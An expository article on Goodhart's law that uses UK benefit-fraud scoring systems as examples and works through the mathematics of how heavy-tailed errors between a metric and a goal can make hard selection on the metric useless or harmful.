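# Heavy-tailed gaps between metrics and goals in automated decisions

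## Metrics, goals and heavy tails

Automated systems often have to choose among people, actions or policies whose real worth nobody can measure in time. They score the options on a proxy for that worth and keep whatever scores highest. This usually works because the proxy and the worth tend to rise together. It can go badly wrong when the proxy occasionally overstates the worth by a large amount, because the top scores then belong mostly to the options with the largest errors.

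The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs such a system. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of how the tool works, a machine-learning classifier uses the details of the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. High-scoring requests go to a member of staff, who reviews the evidence without seeing the score and decides whether to pay. The model therefore determines only which requests get this review. In an October 2026 answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department stated that it does not use artificial intelligence to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

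Three terms describe this choice. The goal (G) is what the decision-maker wants, here to find the requests that really are fraudulent. The metric (M) is the measurable stand-in, here the model's score. The gap (ξ, the Greek letter xi) is the metric minus the goal, so that

M = G + ξ.

If a fraudulent request counts as 1 and an honest one as 0, an honest request with a score of 0.9 has a gap of +0.9, and a fraudulent one with a score of 0.2 has a gap of −0.8. A positive gap means that the score makes an option look better than it is. Here, it makes an honest claimant look like a good candidate for review. Researchers often call the gap the discrepancy or the error.

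Some of the gap in the advances model is systematic. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model flagged each group with how often staff then refused the advance. The model flagged more requests from older claimants than from the comparison group aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those flags proved correct. The summary in the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives the older group as claimants aged 45 and over. DWP decided to retrain the model.

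The harm from a positive gap depends on what happens next. When the advances model flags an honest request, the median delay in payment is one day. The tax authority, HMRC, attached a much heavier consequence to its metric when it used travel records to find child benefit claimants who had left the country. By October 2025 it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that the first rollout cut off more than 8,000 eligible people without warning.

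Ranking by a metric still has an obvious appeal. DWP also reviews existing Universal Credit claims, and the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of reviewed claims were incorrect in 2024–25, so four in five reviews were of correct claims. The department is now testing a model to help select these cases too, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

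### Goodhart's law

The general worry about choosing by a proxy is called Goodhart's law. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* traces the law's first mention to a paper on British monetary management by the economist Charles Goodhart, in the volumes of a conference held in Sydney in July 1975. He claimed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The background was monetary targeting. An encyclopedia entry that circulates online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), apparently by Goodhart himself, explains that central banks had targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and that the relationship then broke down worst for the measures they had chosen. The entry describes the law as a throwaway line with little analysis behind it.

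The best-known wording is later and broader. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version indicates how much worse the measure becomes, or how strongly one has to optimize for it before it gets worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms that the slogan runs together:

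- **Regressional:** whoever selects on an imperfect metric selects for the gap as well as for the goal.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches into a region where the relationship seen among ordinary options no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- **Causal:** the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link, as when someone builds so many windmills on a windy site that the wind there drops.
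- **Adversarial:** other people with goals of their own exploit the metric, as a fraudster does who copies the details of an honest claim.

Heavy tails matter mainly for the regressional variant, which affects every inexact metric. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a gap that follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. In that model, the options with the highest scores are worse than their scores suggest but still better than the rest, so selecting them does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, kept the equation M = G + ξ but changed the distribution of the gap. They proved that whether hard selection helps, achieves nothing or does harm depends on the gap's tail. Most of their results assume that the gap is independent of the goal, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops.

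### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the middle, where the rare large values lie. In a light-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls at least as fast as exponential decay, which shrinks by the same factor with each step of a fixed length. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and its chance shrinks by a larger factor with each step. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance falls more slowly than any exponential decay.

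Power laws are the standard example of heavy-tailed distributions. In a power law, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x to the power −a, where a is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides that chance by 2 to the power a, however large x is. With a = 3, values above 200 are one-eighth as common as values above 100, and values above 2,000 are one-eighth as common as values above 1,000. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Some papers, including El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, give the exponent of the density instead, which is a + 1, so figures from different papers need converting before they can be compared. Other distributions are heavy-tailed too. The log-normal, for example, has a tail heavier than any exponential but lighter than any power law.

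Two distributions can have the same spread and very different tails. The table compares a normal distribution with the simplest power law, the Pareto distribution, which starts at a minimum value and declines from there. The Pareto distribution has a tail exponent of 3 and the same standard deviation as the normal. The table shows how often each produces a value at least a given distance above its mean.

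| Distance above the mean | Normal | Power law, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1 in 6 | 1 in 13 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 741 | 1 in 69 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 198 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 1,049 |

If a million options have normally distributed gaps, the chance that at least one gap lies beyond five standard deviations is about one in four. With the power law, about 5,000 gaps lie beyond five standard deviations, and some 950 of those lie beyond ten. But the power law produces fewer moderate deviations than the normal curve, so somebody who checks a few dozen cases may well conclude that the gap is small and well behaved.

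The standard deviation is a poor unit for measuring heavy tails, because extreme values inflate it. A Pareto distribution with a = 2.5 has a heavier tail than the one in the table, which has a = 3, yet it produces values more than three standard deviations above its mean less often, once in 93 draws against once in 69. It produces more extreme values only much further out. At 100 standard deviations, the rate is 1 in 279,000 for a = 2.5 and 1 in 684,000 for a = 3.

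For small enough exponents the ruler disappears altogether. A mean is a sum of values, each weighted by its probability. The density of a power law falls like x to the power −(a + 1), so the contribution of values near x falls like x to the power −a, and the sum is finite only if a is greater than 1. The variance weights squared values, which adds one more power of x and raises the requirement to a greater than 2. Hence:

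- with a above 2, the mean and the variance are both finite;
- with a above 1 and up to 2, the mean is finite and the variance infinite;
- with a at 1 or below, both are infinite.

Any actual sample has a finite average and variance, but if the underlying variance is infinite, the sample variance does not converge. It jumps whenever a new record value appears and tends to grow with the sample. El-Mhamdi and Hoang exclude these exponents from their power-law results because the correlation between metric and goal is then no longer finite. An analyst who computes a sample correlation anyway gets a number that mostly reflects the largest gap in the sample. Determining the exponent of a real gap is also difficult.

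### Why a good correlation is weak evidence about the top

The tail's importance depends on how hard the system selects. The selected fraction (α) is the share of options that remain after ranking by the metric, so a smaller α means harder selection. A system that flags the top 100 of 10,000 requests has α = 1%. The public cannot work out α for the advances model because DWP withholds the figures on how often and at what scale it uses the tool.

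The usual evidence for a metric is its correlation with the goal, which in this setting comes down to one ratio. The noise-to-signal ratio (ε) is the standard deviation of the gap divided by that of the goal. If gap and goal are independent, the covariance of M and G is just the variance of G, while the variance of M is the variance of G plus that of the gap. Dividing the one by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the correlation ρ:

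ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

A gap half as variable as the goal (ε = 0.5) gives a correlation of 0.89, and a gap one-tenth as variable gives 0.995. The formula does not depend on the shape of the gap's distribution, so two metrics with the same ε have the same correlation even if their gaps have different tails.

Suppose there are 10,000 options whose goal values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One metric has a normally distributed gap from the goal. The other is too high by 10 for ten options chosen at random and exactly right for the other 9,990. For both metrics, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.316 and the correlation with the goal is 0.95. The table gives the expected average goal value of the options that each metric selects.

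| Options kept | α | Perfect metric | Normal gap | Ten huge gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.67 | 2.54 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.37 | 3.21 | 0.00 |

The metric with the huge gaps is the better of the two when 10% of options are selected, but it is worthless when only 0.1% are. The ten options it overrates all score around 10, and hardly any accurate score exceeds 4, so those ten options fill the top ten places. Their average goal value is no different from that of a random draw. Correlation doesn't reveal this because it averages over all 10,000 options, and the ten are only a thousandth of them. DWP's headline result for the advances model, that it is around three times as effective at finding fraud as a random control sample, is also an average over all the requests the model flags, so it doesn't show whether the very highest scores are more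 reliable than those just over the threshold.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to warn that keeping a fraction smaller than about ε may be counterproductive when the gap has a thick tail. Following this rule would mean keeping roughly half of all options at a correlation of 0.9, and about 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any metric in social policy could reach. The rule is too strict as a general limit. The invented population above has an ε of 0.32, and keeping only 1% of it still works well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found that the harm can start at fractions far smaller than ε when the goal has a power-law tail too. The rule does show that a correlation of 0.9 gives little assurance when the tail is unknown.

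### Gaps with a ceiling

Real quantities have limits, but these often make no practical difference to how the gap behaves. A benefit payment cannot exceed the budget, and a test score has a maximum. A distribution with a maximum is light-tailed by the strict definition, since the chance of exceeding the maximum is zero. However, samples may rarely reach that maximum. The largest of n draws from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a is typically around n to the power 1/a times the minimum value. With a = 3 and a million options, that is about 100 times the minimum. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the minimum, only about one in a thousand samples of that size would reach it, so the ceiling would rarely affect a decision.

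A ceiling also makes an infinite variance finite, but not useful. If a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 is cut off at 10,000 times its minimum, its standard deviation is about 17 times the minimum. If the cut-off is a million times the minimum, the standard deviation rises to about 55 times the minimum. The standard deviation therefore depends heavily on the position of the ceiling, which is a matter of cases that almost nobody has observed. The ten huge gaps in the table above also had a ceiling, and they filled the top ten even though none was larger than 10.

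The risk depends on how far the largest possible gap exceeds the ordinary one, and on whether selection among the available options gets close to that maximum. By that test, the advances model is fairly safe for individual requests. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and an advance cannot exceed the claimant's first estimated payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, or about £570 each, so no single wrong flag can be thousands of times worse than a typical one. More extreme gaps are possible when the options are whole policies, because an error in a rule affects everyone it covers.

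## How a heavy-tailed gap defeats selection by a metric

The simplest case to analyse is a gap that is independent of the goal, meaning that good and bad options are equally likely to be overrated or underrated by any given amount. Real gaps often depend on the goal, which can make the outcome much worse, but the independent case isolates the effect of the tail.

### One wrong score in a thousand

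The population described above, in which ten of 10,000 scores are 10 points too high and the rest are exact, is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the system keeps the top 1%, or 100 options. Ten of these are the overrated options, whose average goal is 0, as it would be for any ten options drawn at random. The other 90 are the best 0.9% of the accurately scored options, and their average goal is 2.70. The average over all 100 is therefore 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.43. If the system keeps the top 10%, the overrated options are only 1% of those kept, and the average is 0.99 × 1.76 = 1.74. If it keeps the top 0.1%, it keeps only the overrated options, and the average is 0.

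The number of overrated options is the same in all three cases, but the number of places shrinks, so each halving of the selected fraction doubles the share of places that go to overrated options. The accurately scored options that are selected improve much more slowly, from an average of 1.76 to 2.70 for a tenfold cut in the fraction. At first this improvement outweighs the loss to overrated options. The average goal value peaks at about 2.44, when the system keeps just under 1% of the options, and collapses as the fraction shrinks further.

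Within the selected group, the correlation is 0.08 in the top 10% and −0.78 in the top 1%, because the highest scores in the top 1% belong to the ten options with mediocre goals. In the top 0.1% it is almost exactly 1. All of these options have the same gap of 10, so the metric ranks them perfectly by goal, although as a group they are no better than a random draw. A high correlation among the selected options therefore does not prove that selection has worked, and the average goal can be far above normal even when the correlation is negative.

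Selecting a smaller fraction than the top 0.1% raises the average goal again. In a very large population with the same proportion of errors, the top 0.01% would be the best tenth of the overrated options, with an average goal of 1.75. This recovery happens only because no gap exceeds 10. In a heavy-tailed distribution with no upper limit, larger gaps are always possible.

### The advantage of a better option

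El-Mhamdi and Hoang replace the two-valued gap with continuous distributions and analyse the top-scoring options as the selected fraction shrinks towards zero. Keeping the top fraction α means keeping every option that scores at least some cut-off m. An option with goal value g passes if its gap is at least m − g, so a better option needs a smaller gap.

Compare an option whose goal is 1 with one whose goal is 0. The better option needs a gap of m − 1 and the worse one needs a gap of m. The better option's advantage is the ratio of the two chances:

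P(ξ ≥ m − 1) / P(ξ ≥ m).

The effect of harder selection depends on what happens to this ratio as the cut-off rises:

- With a normal gap, the ratio grows without limit, and worse options all but disappear from the selected group.
- With an exponential gap, it stays the same, because an exponential tail shrinks by the same factor with every step of a given length.
- With a power-law gap, it shrinks towards 1. For a tail exponent of 3 it is 8 at a cut-off of 2, but only 1.37 at a cut-off of 10 and 1.03 at a cut-off of 100.

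With a cut-off of 100 under the power law, an option needs a gap of at least 99 or 100 to pass, depending on its real worth. Gaps that large are almost equally likely in either case, so the option's real worth hardly affects whether it passes.

The table shows the effect on the average goal. Goals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random draw averages 0.50. All three gaps have half the goal's standard deviation (ε = 0.5), which gives a correlation of 0.89 between metric and goal. The exponential and power-law gaps are always positive, but this doesn't affect which options are selected, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

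| Options kept | Perfect metric | Normal gap | Exponential gap | Power-law gap, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

A test that kept the top half, or even the top tenth, would show little difference between these metrics. At 10%, the metric with the power-law gap does slightly better than the one with the exponential gap. The differences become large only when 1% or less is kept.

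These figures differ from those that El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas would give, because their formulas for the evenly spread goal treat its variance as 1. A goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, which the table uses. Their error changes the constants but not the shape of the results.

### Exponential gap: a plateau

In the exponential column, the average goal stops rising once the system keeps fewer than about 14% of the options, although the scores of the selected options keep rising. Below that share, an option with a goal of 1 is always about 1,020 times as likely to pass as one with a goal of 0, so the mix of goals in the selected group stays the same, and the correlation between metric and goal within it is exactly zero.

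The height of the plateau depends on the noise-to-signal ratio, ε. When ε is small, the average goal settles at about 1 − ε/√12, or 1 − 0.29ε. The published formula has ε√12 instead of ε/√12, which makes the loss twelve times too large. When the gap is one-tenth as variable as the goal, the plateau is at 0.97, so an exponential gap does little damage if the metric is otherwise good.

A light tail guarantees only that the better option's advantage does not fade away. It does not guarantee that harder selection keeps improving the result, because the exponential distribution counts as light-tailed.

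### Normal gap: the goal keeps rising

When the gap is normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also use a normally distributed goal. The average goal value of the selected options is then a constant share of what a perfect metric would achieve, equal to the correlation between metric and goal across all options. With a correlation of 0.95, the system gets 95% of the possible improvement whether it keeps half of the options or one in a million.

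The correlation within the selected group still falls. With an overall correlation of 0.95, it is 0.79 in the top 10%, 0.70 in the top 1%, 0.64 in the top 0.1% and 0.51 in the top millionth. For extremely hard selection it is roughly

1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))),

which tends to zero, but very slowly, because the logarithm barely grows. The fall does not mean that the metric has stopped working. Selected options all have high scores, so the metric varies less among them than in the whole population, while the random part of the goal that the metric misses varies as much as before. The same thing happens in any selective admission process, where entry scores predict performance less well among those admitted than they would have among all applicants.

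El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the correlation stays well above zero as long as α is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)). With ε = 0.1, this threshold is about 2 in 10²², a far stricter selection than any real system could carry out.

### Power-law gap: a rise, then a fall

In the power-law column the average goal rises to a peak of 0.88, when the system keeps about 12% of the options, and then falls. For a tail exponent of 3 there is a simple formula for the falling part. Above a cut-off of 7/6, the average goal is

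m/(2m − 1).

The average is 0.75 with a cut-off of 1.5, 0.60 with a cut-off of 3 and 0.53 with a cut-off of 10. As the cut-off rises further, the average approaches 0.50, the same as for a random draw.

The correlation within the selected group turns negative even before the average goal peaks, once the system keeps less than about a quarter of the options. The reason lies in how far a power-law gap tends to overshoot. Suppose that a gap is known to be at least x. Its average excess over x is the area under the tail beyond x, divided by the chance of reaching x. The chance of exceeding y is proportional to y to the power −a, so the area beyond x is proportional to x to the power 1 − a, divided by a − 1. Dividing by x to the power −a leaves

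average excess = x/(a − 1).

The further a power-law gap has already gone, the further it can be expected to go. An option with goal g needs a gap of at least m − g, so once it has passed the cut-off its average score is

m + (m − g)/(a − 1).

The average score of the selected options falls as g rises. With a = 3 and a cut-off of 2, selected options with a goal of 0 have an average score of 3, while those with a goal of 1 average 2.5. Worse options need a larger gap to pass the cut-off, and the larger the gap needed, the further the score tends to exceed the cut-off. Ranking the selected options by score again will therefore tend to put the worse ones first.

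The same reasoning applies to the other two gaps, exponential and normal. When an exponential gap exceeds a threshold, the average overshoot is the same at every threshold, so scores within the selected group don't help predict the goal. For a normal gap, the average overshoot shrinks as the threshold rises. Better options need smaller gaps to be selected, so they overshoot by more on average, and score and goal stay positively correlated within the selected group.

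In the table's power-law example, the correlation within the selected group is −0.27 in the top 8%, −0.18 in the top 1% and −0.10 in the top 0.1%. It returns towards zero because the scores spread out ever more widely while the goals remain between 0 and 1. With the variance corrected, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for very small α becomes

ρ_α ≈ −α^(1/a) / ((a − 1)ε),

where ρ_α is the correlation within the top fraction α. They also show that when the gap is very small compared with the goal, the correlation can approach −1/2, with the worst values for tail exponents near 3. This happens at a selected fraction roughly proportional to ε, which is the origin of their warning against keeping a smaller fraction than that.

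The average goal is lower in the top 0.1% than in the top 8%, although the correlation is closer to zero. So the small negative correlations at the very top don't mean that the goal recovers there.

### Power laws on both sides

Many goals are heavy-tailed too. A few research projects, investments or policies may be worth far more than the rest, in which case a very high score might reflect real value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine this case by giving the goal a power law with tail exponent c and the gap a power law with tail exponent a.

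A very high score almost always comes from either an enormous goal value with an ordinary gap, or an enormous gap with an ordinary goal value. The chance that the goal alone reaches m is proportional to m to the power −c, and the chance that the gap alone does so is proportional to m to the power −a. Hard selection is the right choice if c is smaller than a, because the goal then has the heavier tail. Nearly all the top scores come from large goal values, and the correlation within the selected group tends to 1.

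If the gap has the heavier tail, most of the top scores are errors. The share of genuine ones shrinks in proportion to m to the power −(c − a). But each genuine one has a goal of about m or more, so together they contribute an amount proportional to

m^(1 − (c − a))

to the average goal. This grows with the cut-off if the two exponents differ by less than 1, and vanishes if they differ by more than 1. With c = 3.5 and a = 3, raising the cut-off a hundredfold still raises the average goal about tenfold, even though errors make up a growing majority of the selected options. With c = 5 and a = 3, the average goal falls back to that of a random draw.

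The outcome therefore depends on how far apart the tail exponents are, as well as on which tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative whenever the gap has the heavier tail, but their argument for the sign covers only exponents that differ by more than 1. For closer exponents, the constant in their formula changes sign, and the correlation tends to zero from above. This agrees with their own calculation that the average goal keeps rising in that range.

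When the goal is also heavy-tailed, the harm appears only under stronger selection. In the paper's plotted example, the gap has a tail exponent of 2.5, the goal has one of 6, and ε is 1/256. The harm appears only when the system keeps about one option in four million. Few systems choose among that many people, but a system that generates its own candidates might have that many options.

### The log-normal gap

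El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the log-normal case mathematically, so they computed it numerically for an evenly spread goal. They found a pattern they call "double descent", in which the average goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a higher level. With a smaller gap, the rise slowed for a while instead of reversing. They warn that the computations were noisy because the probabilities involved are so small, and they leave the pattern as an open question.

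The second rise is probably a rounding error. Under a log-normal gap, a better option's advantage in passing the cut-off grows as the cut-off rises, but only up to a point, and then keeps shrinking. In the main example, an option with a goal of 1 is about 850 times as likely to pass a cut-off of 3 as one with a goal of 0. This falls to 65 times at a cut-off of 10 and 2.2 times at a cut-off of 100. Once the advantage is shrinking for every pair of options, the average goal of those that pass can only fall.

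Rounding error is a likely explanation. The computation obtained each tail probability by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which fails in ordinary computer arithmetic once the result drops below about 10⁻¹⁶. The smallest probabilities, which belong to the options with the lowest goal values, round to zero first. The computed average then rises because the worst options have dropped out of the calculation. A second check with a finite set of goal values gave similar results, but it would have had the same problem if it used the same tail probabilities.

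The same example shows that a heavy tail can be harmless until selection becomes very strict. The average goal value starts to fall only when the system keeps fewer than about 7 options in 100,000. If the log-normal gap had a larger spread, the average would start to fall under much less strict selection.

### Two theorems about very high scores

The cases so far depend on particular formulas for the goal and the gap. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Most of the paper is about training language models under a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but two of its theorems cover simple selection, in which the system keeps everything that scores above a threshold t. Kwa et al. note that this kind of selection could also describe an agent that picks at random among all the actions it considers acceptable.

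The first theorem gives conditions under which selection achieves nothing in the limit. In addition to independence, it requires three things:

- The goal has a finite mean.
- The gap is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. If two independent gaps add up to a huge total, then one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Formally, the chance that their sum exceeds x, divided by the chance that a single gap exceeds x, tends to 2. Power laws and log-normal distributions both qualify.
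- The goal's tail is lighter than the gap's by more than a factor of t. Formally, for some p greater than 1, t^p × P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) tends to zero.

Under these conditions, the average goal of the selected options tends to the average of all options as the threshold rises. For two power laws, the third condition requires the exponents to differ by more than 1, the same boundary as in the calculation above. The factor of t is needed because an option's contribution to the average is its probability multiplied by its size, so genuine top scores have to become rare faster than they become large.

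The proof divides the possible goal values into four regions. It uses a boundary h(t) that grows with the threshold, but slowly enough that the gap's tail hardly changes over a distance of h(t).

1. Goals below −h(t) are rare to begin with, and such options need an even larger gap than the others to pass. They contribute almost nothing.
2. Goals between −h(t) and h(t) include nearly all options. They need gaps between t − h(t) and t + h(t), which are almost equally likely, so selection leaves the distribution of goals in this region almost unchanged.
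3. Goals between h(t) and t − h(t) can pass only together with a fairly large gap. Two fairly large values are much less likely than one extreme gap, so these cases disappear in the limit.
4. Goals above t − h(t) can pass more or less unaided, but the third condition makes them too rare to affect the average.

Only the second region survives, and its average is that of the whole population.

This theorem also applies to the log-normal case, because a log-normal gap is subexponential and a goal between 0 and 1 has no tail beyond 1. The average goal must therefore eventually return to 0.50, however it changes before then.

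The second theorem gives conditions under which selection succeeds completely. The gap's tail must become ever steeper, so that P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) tends to zero, and the goal must have a finite mean and no upper limit. The average goal of the selected options then grows without limit, even if the goal is light-tailed. A normal gap satisfies the condition on the tail, but an exponential gap falls under neither theorem because its ratio is constant.

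The proof compares options whose goal value is below some level k with those whose goal value is above k + 1. Options in the second group can pass the threshold with a gap at least 1 smaller. Because the tail steepens, the smaller gap becomes increasingly likely relative to the larger one as the threshold rises, and the first group's share of the selected options falls toward zero. The average goal value of the selected options therefore eventually exceeds k. This holds for every k, so the average grows without bound.

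Both theorems describe what happens as the threshold goes to infinity, and neither shows when the average goal starts to fall. Kwa and colleagues studied this with simulated data. They drew n options, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this 100 times for each n from 1 to 65,536. Best-of-n selection is about as selective as keeping the top 1/n of a large population. The goal had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with an exponent of 10. In most runs the gap had a standard deviation of 1, which again gives a correlation of 0.89 between score and goal.

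With a normal gap, the average goal rose throughout. With log-normal gaps and with t-distributed gaps whose tail exponents were 3 or 5, it rose at first and then declined. In five of these six combinations of gap and goal, the decline began when n was between about 100 and 1,000. In the sixth, which paired the t-distributed gap of exponent 5 with the t-distributed goal, the average goal peaked only near the end of the range of n. With a Lévy-distributed gap, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never raised the goal noticeably above the average.

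The simulation confirms the direction of the theory, using distributions chosen to satisfy the theory's assumptions. A gap that looks moderate by its standard deviation can make selection counterproductive at about the top 1% to 0.1%, a level of selectivity that real systems can easily reach.

### What the labels mean

The three papers use some of the same names for these outcomes, sometimes with different meanings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify outcomes by the correlation within the selected group. They call Goodhart's law "weak" if that correlation goes to zero and "strong" if it becomes negative. They also define an "infinite" version, in which the goal becomes infinitely bad, but this requires a gap that depends on the goal.

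*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* looks mainly at the average goal. The effect is "benign" if the correlation fades but the goal still approaches its maximum, and "weak" if the average goal stays below some level short of the maximum. The formal definition of "strong" requires the goal to fall to its minimum, which is much worse than a negative correlation. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" for an average goal that returns to the level of a random draw.

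| Case | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal gap, normal goal | Weak, in a very mild form | Benign | Not catastrophic |
| Exponential gap, bounded goal | Weak | Weak | Not catastrophic |
| Power-law gap, bounded goal | Strong | Weak | Catastrophic |

The last row describes one situation that has three names. A reader who finds the term "weak" in one paper and "strong" in another could easily conclude that the papers' mathematics conflicts, when only their terms differ.

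The exponential case also shows that a summary by tail type can be misleading. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* lists a light-tailed goal with an independent light-tailed gap as benign. A bounded goal with an independent exponential gap fits that description, but the goal plateaus below its maximum, so the case is weak by the paper's own definition.

### The floor under an independent gap

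"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a return to the average goal value of a random draw. If the gap is independent of the goal, selection by the metric cannot push the average below that level, whatever the cut-off, the tails, or the correlation between the metric and the goal.

The reason is that a better option never has a smaller chance of passing. An option with goal g passes with probability P(ξ ≥ m − g), and this probability can only rise or stay the same as g rises. Selection therefore gives better options at least as much weight as worse ones. In symbols, the average goal of the selected options exceeds the overall average by

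Cov(G, P(ξ ≥ m − G)) / α,

where P(ξ ≥ m − G) stands for the passing probability at each goal value. The covariance of a quantity with a non-decreasing function of itself is never negative.

So when El-Mhamdi and Hoang call further selection harmful in the power-law case, they mean that it does worse than milder selection. In the table above, keeping the top 0.01% instead of the top 10% lowers the average goal from 0.88 to 0.57. The stricter selection loses most of what could have been gained by using the metric, but it does not do worse than chance.

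That can still be a serious failure. The floor applies to averages, and a decision-maker who picks a single policy may get a result below it. With the table's power-law gap, an option chosen at random from the top 10% by score has about a 4% chance of being worse than the average option, and one chosen from the top millionth has about a 48% chance. The decision-maker may be more confident in the second option because its score is so much higher.

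The floor also depends on how good the options in the pool are. If most of the available policies would do damage, a random draw from them would probably do damage too. In fraud detection, most people in the pool are honest, so a metric whose top scores are all errors would send investigators to people who have done nothing wrong.

Even this guarantee requires the gap to be independent of the goal. If the worst options have the heaviest-tailed gaps, they can be more likely than good ones to pass a high cut-off, and the average goal value of the selected options can then fall below that of a random draw.

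## When the gap depends on the goal or on the policy itself

A small change to the population of 10,000 options makes hard selection harmful instead of useless. As before, 9,990 scores are exact, but the other ten options now have a goal value of −5 and a score of +5. Their gap is still 10, but they are almost certainly the worst options in the pool. The correlation between metric and goal is still 0.95.

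| Options kept | α | Average goal, faulty options average 0 | Average goal, faulty options at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.74 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.43 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.00 | −5.00 |

The ten bad options lower the average by only 0.05 in the top 1,000 and by 0.5 in the top 100. The average peaks at about 2.07 when the system keeps 2% of the options, and it is negative when the system keeps 25 or fewer options. An analyst who knew only the correlation and the results for the top 10% could hardly tell the two populations apart.

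The lower bound that holds when the gap is independent of the goal no longer applies. For example, an option with a goal value of −5 and a metric score of 5 passes every cut-off up to 5, while an accurately scored option with a goal value of 1 fails any cut-off above 1.

### Unbiased at every level and still harmful

The ten faulty options make the metric badly biased for terrible options, but a metric can also be unsafe when it is right on average for options of every quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved this with a worst-case example in which the gap has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, yet the average goal of the selected options falls without limit as the cut-off rises. Gap and goal are uncorrelated in this example, so the formula ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²) still holds, and the overall correlation between metric and goal can be arbitrarily close to 1.

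The goal in the example is never positive. Its distance below zero follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so a random draw averages −1. For an option with goal g, the gap takes a fixed negative value half of the time. Otherwise it follows a power law with tail exponent

a(g) = 3 + 1/(1 − g).

The best options, with a goal of 0, have a tail exponent of 4. The exponent falls to 3.5 at a goal of −1 and 3.1 at −9, so worse options have slightly heavier tails. The fixed negative value and the scale of the power law keep the mean and variance constant.

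The chance of passing a high cut-off m is roughly proportional to m to the power −a(g). Multiplying this by the frequency of each goal value shows that options with goal −h appear among those selected in proportion to

exp(−h − ln m/(1 + h)).

The first term reflects the rarity of bad options, and the second reflects the disadvantage of a lighter tail. This disadvantage shrinks as h grows. The expression is largest where 1 + h equals √(ln m), so most selected options have goal values near 1 − √(ln m), which falls without limit as m rises.

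The average falls extremely slowly, though. With ε = 0.5, selection works well at first, and the top 0.25% average about −0.35. The average drops back to −1, the level of a random draw, when the system keeps roughly one option in 65,000. At one in 85 million, it is about −1.8. Reaching −9 would require keeping about one in 10¹¹⁹. So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on the mean and variance of the gap, but at any selected fraction a real system could reach, its own example does little harm, far less than the ten faulty options in the first table.

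### When dependence is harmless

Not every dependence is dangerous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* works through the case in which goal and gap jointly follow a normal distribution with covariance c. The average goal above a high cut-off m is then about

m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the gap, this factor is always positive, and the average goal rises without limit. The correlation within the selected group still approaches zero, as it does without covariance.

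The factor can be negative only if the gap varies more than the goal and their covariance is strongly negative. Hard selection then lowers the goal without limit, even though both distributions are light-tailed. But the overall correlation between metric and goal has the same sign as the factor, so an analyst would see from the start that higher metric values tend to go with lower goal values.

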